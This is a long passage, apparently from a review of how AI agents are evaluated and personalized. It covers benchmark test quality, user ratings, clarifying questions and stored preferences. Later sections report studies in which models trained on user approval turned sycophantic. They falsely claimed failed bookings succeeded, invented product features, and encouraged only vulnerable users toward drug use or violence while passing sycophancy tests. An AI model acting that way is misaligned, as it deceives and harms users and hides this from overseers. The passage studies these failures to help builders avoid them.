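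OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common label was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass.

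Audits tend to find fewer checks that are too lenient than too strict, because they usually start from failures. *τ-bench*, for example, looked for faulty answers among the tasks that no run had solved. This is a good way to find checks that are too strict, but it would miss a task that every agent passes by doing half the work.

### Expert review

METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

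METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. A builder who treats one expert's verdict as the truth can expect a lot of noise.

The maintainers also recorded whether they rejected a change because it didn't fix the fault, broke other code, or was of poor quality, which included ignoring the project's standards. Failing to fix the fault is a task error. A working fix in a style the maintainers dislike is closer to our traveller's long layover, unless the project has written its style down. METR's form recorded these reasons separately, which a single accept-or-reject button would not have done.

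METR's and OpenAI's results seem to conflict on how often tests reject good code, but the difference may come from how the problems were chosen. The maintainers in METR's study looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have bad tests. METR's sample was also small. The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a rejected change.

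Expert review suits work whose quality depends on many unwritten criteria. It is expensive, and the developer pays for it. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly. Vaghasiya and colleagues needed 89 hours to review 496 benchmark tasks, or about 10.8 minutes each. At that rate, a company with 10,000 bookings a month would need 1,800 hours to review them all, or 36 hours to review a random sample of 200.

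A language model can do the review for much less money, but its verdicts are less stable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one benchmark 23 times with a language-model judge, and the same agent's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The scores varied partly because the agent doesn't act identically each time and partly because the judge writes new criteria for every run. Some of these researchers work for a company, CoreThink AI, and the paper introduces its own benchmark, so its criticism of rival benchmarks needs independent confirmation.

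### The user's own verdict

Asking the user is free for the developer, and she knows better than anyone what she wanted. It is less clear whether she can tell if the agent did the task correctly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared τ-bench's automatic reward with the judgments of people who had played the customer in 495 conversations. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those scored as successes to be failed or only partly successful.

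Participants approved of at most 67% of the conversations that the checker passed, a slightly lower share than of those it failed. The statistical association between their verdicts and the checker's was 0.168, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (one verdict fully determines the other).

An overly strict checker may explain part of the gap, but its known faults seem too few to explain all of it. The checker accepts only one final database, so it fails an agent that finds another solution or picks the wrong payment card. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with human users, which leaves about 180 failures. Participants approved of about 127 of these, or 26% of all conversations. When Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 112 τ²-bench tasks, the experts reversed 8 failures, or 7% of the tasks, and 3 passes. The comparison is rough because that audit used the revised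 benchmark and a different agent, which may have had fewer failures to reverse.

The participants may also have missed errors. They saw the customer's instructions and some of the agent's intermediate steps, but a wrong entry in the database wouldn't necessarily show in the chat. An agent that broke the company's rules to give a refund would please the customer but fail the check. Carelessness probably isn't the main cause, since the researchers kept only conversations that a language model judged well played and thoughtfully rated. In a trial on 51 conversations, the model accepted 36, and 34 of those deserved to be accepted. But this filter couldn't show whether a participant's verdict was correct.

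Participants also depart from their scripts. If a participant forgets to ask for one of two scripted changes, the agent won't make it, and the checker will fail the agent because the reference answer includes both. The participant still leaves satisfied, because the agent did what they asked.

The survey let participants answer that the task had failed because of a policy that the agent clearly explained. Of the conversations with this answer, 81% received a reward of 1, which is correct if the policy did forbid the request. If the 33% includes these conversations, some of the apparent disagreement comes from participants reporting a task as failed when the agent had correctly refused it.

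To find out how much each explanation contributes, experts would have to read the conversations where the two verdicts differ. Until then, the 70.6% is good evidence that the two measures can't replace each other, but it is only weak evidence about which one is right.

A real traveller has more at stake than a participant playing a role, and she can easily check her name, the date and the length of the layover. But she would have to repeat the agent's search to check whether the fare was the lowest. The programmers who rated PPP, by contrast, had the reference solution to consult.

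How strongly a user's complaint indicates an error depends on how accurate the agent is. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings and gets 950 right. Users complain about half of the wrong bookings and mistakenly complain about 3% of the right ones. That gives 25 justified complaints and about 29 mistaken ones. If the agent improves to 990 right bookings, the same rates give 5 justified complaints and about 30 mistaken ones. These rates are invented, but the share of complaints that are mistaken rises whenever the agent improves and its users don't get better at judging its work.

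### Outcomes that appear later

Some errors appear only after the task is over. An airline may refuse to board a traveller because the name on her ticket doesn't match her passport, or a software team may have to undo a change that passed its tests. Such outcomes are useful as evidence for tasks whose results somebody records. They cost little to collect, but the user suffers the consequences of the mistake, and the agent's developer may wait months to learn of it.

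Outcomes are also hard to attribute. The traveller may cancel because the agent booked the wrong day or because her meeting moved. A missed connection may be the agent's fault if it left only 30 minutes to change planes, but not if snow closed the airport. And she may never discover some errors, such as the agent overlooking a flight that was $200 cheaper.

### A complaint about the cheapest fare

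Suppose the traveller asks for the cheapest flight on 3 March, and the agent buys a $1,400 flight with a 19-hour layover. The next day she writes, "That fare was ridiculous." The saved search results show that no flight on 3 March cost less.

As far as the search went, the agent did the task correctly. The user may have found a lower fare on a site the agent doesn't search, which would be a task error the check couldn't detect. The price may have fallen overnight. She may have been willing to fly on 4 March, which is a preference worth storing, or she may simply be annoyed with the airline.

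Suppose she is annoyed with the airline and would pay up to $25 to avoid an hour of waiting. Flight B would have cost $31.25 per hour saved, so A was the right choice for her. But the agent treats the complaint as evidence that she cares more about price than it had assumed, and lowers its estimate of what an hour is worth to her to $10.

For her next trip she asks for a flight without mentioning price. One costs $1,500 with a 19-hour layover and another $1,700 with a 3-hour layover, so each hour saved costs $12.50. She would want the shorter layover, but the agent buys the cheaper flight. A correct booking and a mistaken note have now produced a real preference error. If she then complains about the layover, the agent may conclude that her preferences have changed. And if the developer uses her first complaint as a training reward, training will discourage the steps that found the lowest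 fare.

The opposite mistake, treating a fault as a preference, is just as harmful. If the search tool had failed and missed a $1,200 flight, her complaint would have been justified. If the agent then only noted that she likes low fares, it would be right about her preference but would leave the fault in place for every other customer.

### A rule for the records

A complaint should change the user's profile only after evidence other than the complaint has settled whether the agent did the task correctly. In practice:

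1. When the agent acts, save the request, the options it saw and the resulting record.
2. Store the complaint in the user's own words, with no interpretation. If it covers two matters, such as a wrong date and a long layover, make two entries.
3. Check each entry against the saved evidence and record the verdict as correct, wrong or undecided, together with who or what gave it.
4. If the task result was wrong, log a task error and leave the profile alone.
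5. If it was correct, add a preference to the profile only if the user's words identify one, and link the note to the complaint so that somebody can later remove it.
6. If the verdict is undecided, keep the entry out of both the profile and the training data until an expert or a later outcome settles it.

The task entry for the fare complaint would be "correct, lowest fare in the saved search results". The preference entry would stay empty because "ridiculous" doesn't show what she would have chosen instead.

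## Asking the user questions

The traveller's complaint about the fare gave the agent no preference to store. Before buying the ticket, the agent could have asked whether she would pay $500 more to wait 16 hours less. That would have been a *clarifying question*, a request for information that the user's instructions leave out. A builder has to decide whether, when and what the agent should ask, and what it should store from the answer.

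### Details in the history and details only the user knows

An agent shouldn't ask for something it can look up. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the missing details of each request by where the agent can find them. If a user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the restaurant is *inferable* from past reservations. The time and party size are *ask-only*, because they depend on plans that only the user knows.

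The test, published in October 2026, has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The agent receives a log of 3,051 past events, such as payments, messages and bookings, and can then operate the apps or ask the user a question. On average, a task leaves out 1.98 details that the agent can infer and 0.89 that it can learn only by asking. The agent succeeds only if it carries out every operation and gets every detail right.

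The seven models tested carried out 77.5% to 91.6% of the required operations but fully completed only 26.2% to 47.7% of the tasks. They got 62% to 76% of the details they could infer right, but only 21% to 51% of those they had to ask for, largely because they asked just 0.08 to 0.35 questions per task. Even Claude Opus 5, which had the highest success rate, obtained only 44% of the details it had to ask for. Between 23% and 40% of the models' requests for information were unnecessary.

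Ning and colleagues read through failed attempts and found that the agent had sometimes noticed missing information and guessed, and had sometimes not noticed it. One agent had to book a round trip without knowing the dates, and it left the app's pre-filled dates in place. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's usual option was unavailable, so they seem to respond better to a visible obstacle than to missing information they have to notice themselves. A builder might therefore get an agent to ask more questions by removing default values from the booking form.

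A longer history doesn't solve this. Giving Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events raised its score on inferable details from 35% to 63%, and the full log added nothing further. But as the researchers gave it more history, it asked the user less, even about things that weren't in the record, and the share of ask-only details it obtained fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

The researchers also tried making two of the models look for gaps and ask about them before starting work.

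| Model and procedure | Tasks fully completed | Ask-only details obtained | Requests that were necessary | Questions sent per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, asks when it chooses | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asks before starting | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asks when it chooses | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asks before starting | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

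One message can contain several requests. From these figures, Claude Sonnet 5 went from about 0.4 requests per task to about 1.8, of which one was unnecessary. That is nearly ten more requests for each additional task it completed correctly, compared with about eight for Qwen3.8-27B. Whether the extra requests are worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. Ten requests are reasonable to avoid buying the wrong nonrefundable ticket but excessive to avoid buying the wrong brand of milk.

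All the data belong to one fictional user, Jordan Avery, whom Claude Sonnet 5 plays from a written profile. The researchers checked 89 of its replies and found that 86 fitted the profile and answered exactly what the agent had asked. Where the history gave weak or mixed evidence of a preference, human reviewers changed the data until the evidence was clear, so real histories will probably be harder to interpret. For preferences the agent could learn only by asking, the reviewers also tried to choose answers that differed from the app's defaults, so that guessing would fail. Real users will sometimes prefer the defaults, so asking will help less.

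### What an answer is worth for one task

An agent that notices a gap in its knowledge still has to decide whether asking about it is worth the user's time. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent estimates how much better its choice would be if it knew the answer, and asks only if this gain exceeds the burden of asking.

In the earlier example, flight B costs $500 more than flight A and saves 16 hours. Suppose the agent considers it equally likely that the traveller values an hour at $20 or $50 (invented figures). At $20, the saved hours are worth $320 to her, so B leaves her $180 worse off than A. At $50, they are worth $800, so B leaves her $300 better off. If the agent can't ask, it should buy B, which is better by $60 on average. If it asks first, it buys A in the first case and B in the second, which leaves her $150 better off on average than always buying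 A. Her answer is therefore worth $90, and the agent should ask unless she would rather lose $90 than answer the question.

Now suppose that an hour is worth either $40 or $60 to her, and the agent doesn't know which. She would want B in both cases, so her answer wouldn't help the agent choose. An agent that tried to remove every uncertainty about her would ask anyway.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, shopping and flight choice. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which differed in the task and in how heavily the researchers chose to penalize each question.

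### Preferences that pay off over many tasks

This rule counts only the benefit to the current task, so it misses small preferences that recur. Suppose that asking the traveller whether she prefers an aisle seat takes her 2 units of effort, and that knowing the answer improves each booking by 0.5 units (also invented). At every booking the agent compares 0.5 with 2 and doesn't ask, however often she flies.

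Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, add up the gains over later tasks instead. If the gain is the same each time, a question pays when

expected number of relevant future tasks > cost of asking ÷ gain per task.

Asking about the seat places a burden of 2 units on the user, and the answer adds 0.5 units of benefit per booking. The question is therefore worth asking if the agent expects more than four future bookings (2 ÷ 0.5 = 4). After five, the benefit is 2.5 units. The burden includes both the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing something personal. Within a limit on effort per conversation, the agent asks the questions with the most benefit relative to their burden. It saves the others for later and skips anything the user has refused to answer.

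In an October 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues tested this on 180 synthetic users, each with 27 attributes and a series of tasks such as choosing hotels and scheduling meetings. Task scores range from 0 to 1, and the table gives averages per user over ten tasks.

| When the agent asks | Questions | Total task score | Score after subtracting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| When the answer pays off in the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
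| When the answer pays off over future tasks | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| About everything unknown | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |

The future-task rule, which counts a preference's value in later tasks, scored highest after subtracting the burden of asking questions, but its lead of 0.09 points over the current-task rule fell just short of statistical significance. Over 20 tasks, 576 missing preferences were worth asking about, and 198 of them (34.4%) were worth it only because they would be used repeatedly. The current-task rule obtained 10 of these 198, and the future-task rule obtained 159. As the theory predicts, the future-task rule's lead was larger among the 120 users who had such preferences, at 0.26 points on a score of about 13.5, or 2%.

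The future-task rule also leads the agent to ask too many questions. A version that knew the users' answers and all their future tasks obtained only 89 of the 198 preferences and still scored higher than the rule did. Assuming that every type of task was equally likely worked just as well as predicting what each user would do next, so a builder could first try the rule without a forecasting model.

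A program answered the questions in these tests, giving the exact value from the user's hidden profile or refusing if the matter was highly sensitive. It never gave a vague answer or lost patience, and the designers chose the penalty for each question. If questions bothered people about 60% more than the designers assumed, and the agents kept asking the same ones, the lead over the current-task rule would disappear. (This follows from the paper's averages, but the paper doesn't report it.) The case for asking ahead therefore depends on how real people react to questions.

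### What questions cost real people

The best evidence here on that point comes from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 180 people. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before giving them a plan, and gave the other half a plan straight away. Two of the three plans each person saw contained a planted error that broke a requirement listed on the screen.

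People rated the questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. They also felt better understood and asked for fewer taste-based changes (in 11% of cases instead of 19%).

But people who had answered questions then checked the plans less carefully. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each plan, compared with 81 seconds for people who had answered none. They accepted 52% of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39% for the other group. They also accepted more of the correct plans, 76% compared with 61%, so part of the effect was useful.

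Participants often missed errors close to what the assistant had asked about. In the smart-lock task, the assistant asks whether the user wants to install the lock personally. A faulty plan follows the answer but has the lock arriving in two weeks, when the user needs it installed within one. Participants accepted 60% of the plans with an error in a part that a question had covered, and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. Perhaps people consider a topic settled once they have discussed it, or perhaps they trust a plan more when it follows their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

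This is a problem for methods such as PAHF, which rely on both answers and corrections, because getting answers may reduce corrections. A builder can compensate by running extra task checks on whatever the agent has just asked about. Treating acceptance as approval would also be a mistake, with or without questions, because people in both groups accepted correct plans only about one and a half times as often as faulty ones.

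The low burden in this experiment is close to a best case. The researchers had selected the most useful questions from a larger set, each question had two ready-made answers, and the participants were paid to finish. Three decisions in 17 minutes can't show whether a customer would still answer questions in the third month. Programmers do seem to work with an agent that stops to ask. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of its programming agent, Claude Code. On complex tasks, the agent paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. An agent that waits for its user to step in would probably learn less, though the comparison doesn't show how many of the questions were necessary.

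### Wording the question

Some questions are a burden because the user can't answer them. PPP's training penalizes such questions, but rewording can also make many of them answerable. For example, the traveller may not know what an hour of her time is worth, but she can choose between flights A and B in seconds.

One of Ning and colleagues' criteria for a good question is that the user should be able to answer it from what they plausibly know, given the context in the message. If only a few answers are possible, the message should list them. In their experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave one benefit and one drawback for each option, so participants could see what they were giving up.

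There is some evidence that listing the options improves the answers too. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025) studied how people respond when an AI collects information for a project, and found that answers chosen from a list scored higher for clarity than free text. Some participants wanted to know the reason for a question, including one who asked why the questions were about feelings and behavior when the project was visual. Others wanted to go back and revise their answers.

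A list can also force a false answer from someone whose real preference isn't on it. The traveller may want neither A nor B, or may not care, and an agent that records her pick as a preference will be wrong. So the list should include "neither" and "no preference", and the agent shouldn't rephrase the question when she picks one of these.

### When to ask

An early question can save the agent from doing work it will have to undo, but some questions make sense only after it has explored its environment. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of timing by removing information from task descriptions and supplying it at different points. They defined these points as fractions of the number of steps an agent with full instructions would need.

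On one set of short tasks, agents that weren't told what to produce solved 40% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Telling them after 10% of the work raised this to 78%, close to the 80% they reached with full instructions. Telling them after 30% of the work raised it only to 50%, and telling them after 70% no longer helped. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly. Agents that never got it solved 33% of the tasks, compared with 46% when they got it after 10% of the work and 36% when they got it halfway through.

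Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none, but their figures don't support this for every kind of information. On software tasks, supplying a missing rule or limit 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 56% to 68%. The samples are also small, with as few as five combinations of task and model for some kinds of information. The researchers inserted the correct answer themselves, so the results measure the effect of a perfect reply rather than the reply a user would write.

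In 300 sessions where models could choose to question a simulated user, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, around the midpoint, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The newer models in iPrefBench still asked too seldom.

The agent has to ask the traveller for the date and destination first, because every later step depends on them. It should wait until it has search results to ask about the layover, since she can't weigh a 16-hour layover against an unknown price. But it has to ask before it pays, because the ticket may be nonrefundable.

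Preferences for future trips can usually wait as well. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, when a preference was worth asking about only because the answer could be reused, the version with access to future tasks never had to ask before the first task that needed it. The agent can therefore ask the user about seats during her first flight booking, when the question makes obvious sense to her, rather than during a hotel booking.

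### What to store from the answer

The agent should first decide whether an answer applies beyond the current task. "Four people, at eight" describes tomorrow's dinner, and an agent that stores it as a preference will book tables for four when the user wants to eat alone. Her usual seat, by contrast, is worth storing. If the agent can't tell whether an answer applies more widely, it can store the answer with the occasion and leave it out of the general profile.

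Many lasting preferences also come with conditions. Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, interviewed five older adults about 74 to 85 household tasks each. One wanted a robot to water the plants on weekdays but only give a reminder at weekends, when they had time to do it themselves. Another was happy for the robot to put away the pots, but not while they were asleep. Writing the preferences out as explicit rules would have required an average of 76.5 rules for every 100 situations.

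The researchers asked four things about each task: what the robot should do, why, whether the answer would change under certain conditions, and where else it would apply. They then trained a small model for each person. With labels for 40 tasks, it predicted the right behavior 71% of the time. Without the reasons in its training data, accuracy fell to 64%. Asking why therefore seems to help with new situations, but four questions about each of 40 tasks could mean as many as 160 questions. Today's language models should need fewer examples than this 2024 system, though they still can't account for a condition that nobody has mentioned.

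A profile that stores only pairs such as "seat: aisle", like the one in Wang and colleagues' tests, cannot record when a preference applies. A traveller who says "aisle" while booking a 16-hour flight may still want a window on a short one. The agent should keep her words, the date, the trip and the options it showed her. It can then treat the answer as firm for long flights and as a guess for short ones.

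Stored answers also go out of date, and having one can stop the agent from asking again, as happened with PAHF's questions-only version. In iPrefBench, some histories include a recent change in the user's preferences, such as a switch from mostly booking window seats to choosing the aisle in recent months. The models got fewer personal details right on these tasks than on the benchmark as a whole.

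The value-of-asking rule can include this risk. In the seat example, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance before each booking that the traveller's preference has changed for good, and that an outdated answer is useless but harmless. The expected number of bookings that benefit is then 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, and it takes six bookings to pass four instead of five. If the chance is one in five, the sum never gets above four, and the question never pays for itself. (This extends the rule of Wang and colleagues, who leave changing preferences to future work.)

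The agent can reduce the risk by asking again when the evidence changes, for example when the traveller picks a window seat herself twice in a row. The second question can be easier to answer than the first. "Aisle again, or window this time?" takes one word to answer, and the agent can include it in the message where it asks her to approve the fare.

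## Collecting ratings, and what training on them does

The traveller can answer a question about seats with one word and rate a finished booking with one tap. Because the rating comes afterward, it can also reflect things neither she nor the agent thought to mention. But a tap gives little information, and most users rarely rate anything.

### What each kind of rating shows

Suppose she gives a thumbs-down to flight A, the cheap one with the 19-hour layover. The agent can't tell whether she disliked the layover, the airline or the way the agent wrote its messages. A star rating also shows how satisfied she was, but one person's four stars may be another's five. If she gives three stars, the agent should compare that with her own earlier ratings, not with other people's.

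A choice between two options reveals more. Her choice of flight B over flight A, for example, shows the minimum an hour of her time is worth to her, but not whether she liked either flight.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies mostly get thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users, rather than comparisons of two answers to the same request. Similarly, users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a message to give it a "Love" reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on these reactions, with answers labeled 1 if they received a Love and 0 if they didn't. An answer that satisfied a user who didn't react therefore gets the same label as an answer the user hated.

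### How often people rate, and who does

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of records from a programming assistant used by Google's developers. The 372 developers sampled, who had each made more than ten requests, rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. At that rate, the average developer would give about three ratings a year. The researchers attribute this to developers having little reason to interrupt their work.

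Other products have similarly low rates, although researchers count them differently. *UXBench* (2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with an AI assistant, or about one in 615. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), students learning English rated about 3% of the AI comments they viewed on their essays. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) reports that in video recommendation, an older form of personalization, 60% of users flagged at most one unwanted video in every 1,000 they saw.

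A few people also supply most of the ratings. In the essay study, 259 students gave 588 ratings, but 188 of them rated only once. The other 71 students gave 400 ratings, or 68% of the total. About 92% of the ratings were likes, which could mean that the comments were good or that students who disliked them didn't rate them. A developer who trains on such data mostly learns what a small, self-selected group approves of.

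### Whether people repeat their own ratings

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to compare pairs of AI answers, then to judge the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better".

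This figure gives a rough estimate of how often a single judgment is wrong. Suppose each person has a stable preference between two answers, and each of their two judgments independently matches it with probability *q*. The judgments then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.68 when *q* = 0.8. On these assumptions, one judgment in five fails to match the person's own preference. The estimate ignores ties, and with only 75 comparisons the true rate of agreement could easily be 57% or 79%.

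### What ten ratings a year can settle

If the traveller uses her agent 20 times a week for all kinds of errands and rates 1% of these interactions, a somewhat higher share than Google's developers rated, she gives 20 × 52 × 0.01 ≈ 10 ratings a year.

Assume also that she has five yes-or-no preferences, such as whether to pay more for a short layover, and that her answer to each may differ between work trips and holidays, so the agent has ten answers to learn. Suppose each rating concerns exactly one of these answers and is right 80% of the time. For each answer, the agent follows the majority of the ratings, and guesses if there are none or they tie.

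| How the ten ratings fall | Chance that the agent gets a given preference right |
|---|---|
| All on one preference | 98% |
| Five on each of two preferences | 94% |
| One on each of ten preferences | 80% |
| At random among ten preferences | 70% |
| No ratings at all | 50% |

The fourth row is closest to real use, because the traveller doesn't plan her ratings to cover every case. After a year the agent gets about seven of the ten preferences right, compared with five by guessing. It would do worse with real thumb ratings, since they don't show which preference they are about, and some of her preferences may change during the year. The agent could cover all ten by asking one question every five weeks.

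So ten ratings can be enough to identify a strong preference that holds in every context, such as a dislike of overnight flights if she marks down every one. After ruling out a task error, the agent can also respond to a thumbs-down by asking what she disliked.

A developer with a million such users receives ten million ratings a year, plenty to train a model they all share.

### How training on approval goes wrong

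The trouble starts with an ordinary training procedure:

1. The model gives users answers that vary in how accurate they are and how pleasant they are to read.
2. Users rate what they can see at that moment. They may not be able to tell whether the agent did the task correctly, and they don't yet know how its advice will turn out.
3. Some accurate answers therefore get a thumbs-down, and some wrong but agreeable ones get a thumbs-up.
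4. Training makes answers like the approved ones more likely, whether users approved of the accuracy or the flattery.
5. The developer releases the new model, collects ratings on its answers and trains again, so a small bias can grow.

The result is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they need accurate information or a correction.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a gap between two averages. Let *U* be how well things turn out for the user after the conversation, given her preferences. Her immediate rating reflects the average of *U* over the situations she *believes* she may be in, while her expected outcome is the average over the situations she is actually likely to be in. The agent can raise the first average either by finding her a better flight or by making her too optimistic about a bad one.

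Suppose a trip is worth 100 points to a user if she makes her connection and 0 if she misses it, and she has a 60% chance of making it. The ticket is then worth 60 points on average, and her rating reflects that value if the agent tells her the odds. If the agent instead calls the connection "comfortable" and she comes to believe that her chance is 95%, her rating of the same ticket reflects 95 points. Training on these ratings therefore rewards the agent for misleading her.

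The researchers observed this in a simulated shop, where a chatbot advised customers who couldn't see the products' features. As the researchers trained it on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the customers' actual benefit fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot said that two models had it when none did.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

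On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and the ratings probably amplified the shift. The company published no figures and no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so their role is plausible but unmeasured. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem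 to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also helped the update pass its tests. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. A model trained to earn good ratings will tend to do well on such a test, even if it earns them by flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because the users seemed to like the model.

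### How strongly people reward flattery

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used three large collections of human choices between AI answers to test whether people simply prefer to hear that they are right, as the GPT-4o case might suggest. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact.

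Results seem to depend heavily on the raters and their instructions. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters are probably more like a product's own users, since they are members of the public choosing the answer they like. A company could therefore find little bias toward agreeable answers in its paid raters' judgments but a strong bias in its customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

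Customer ratings show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They found a higher-than-average share of thumbs-up among interactions that could lead users to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment or act against their own values. This doesn't prove that users liked those features of the interactions, because nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer in the same conversation.

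When users had apparently already acted against their own values, or made judgments that weren't really theirs, the conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average and often contained signs of regret. But when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, the conversations still got more thumbs-up than average. People seem to give lower ratings when they notice the harm, and someone who has come to believe something false usually hasn't noticed.

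### A model that learned whom to manipulate

The 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues show how severe the problem can become. The researchers used small language models of that time, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and simulated users whose ratings came from another language model. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations before the next round. They tested four kinds of conversation: therapy, travel and other bookings, advice on risky decisions, and politics.

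In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead ignored the error and asked for more details, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York.

The therapy experiment tested what happens when few users reward bad behavior. Only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to a model that encouraged them in behavior such as drug use or violence. A model that encouraged everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, so getting the highest reward required telling the two groups apart. The model learned to do this from the users' background descriptions, encouraging the vulnerable 2% and giving everyone else normal advice.

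The harmful behavior is a form of personalization, because the model adapts to what each user rewards. It is also hard to detect, because the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores before and after training.

The researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward harmful answers, so the experiments show what training can do if such people exist, but not how many there are. They also found similar effects in other models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are small by current standards. In a real booking service, checking the airline's record would immediately expose the false claim of success, but not an agent that had talked the traveller out of her trip.

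### Flattery from a stored profile

Reading a profile of the user can also make an agent more sycophantic, even without any training on ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular imaginary person when it shouldn't. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

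Another person's profile had little effect, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The personas were synthetic and the messages deliberately tempting, so the rate would probably be different for real users.

Other tests also find large differences between models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) associates stored profiles with 45% more agreement in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but finds no significant change in GPT 5.1. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that read the plain chat history, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from conversations. Perhaps a short note leaves out the doubts and conditions that surrounded the original remark.

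*PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes three ways a stored note can lead to flattery. The model may repeat a belief the user holds, praise something the user identifies with, or defer to expertise the user claims. Suppose the traveller's profile describes her as a seasoned flyer who considers 45 minutes enough for any connection, and she asks whether she can change planes in Los Angeles in that time. The note is good evidence that she dislikes waiting, but it is not evidence of how long the transfer takes. An agent that answers "yes, as you know" has treated her opinion as task ground truth.

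### Asking for the rating after the outcome

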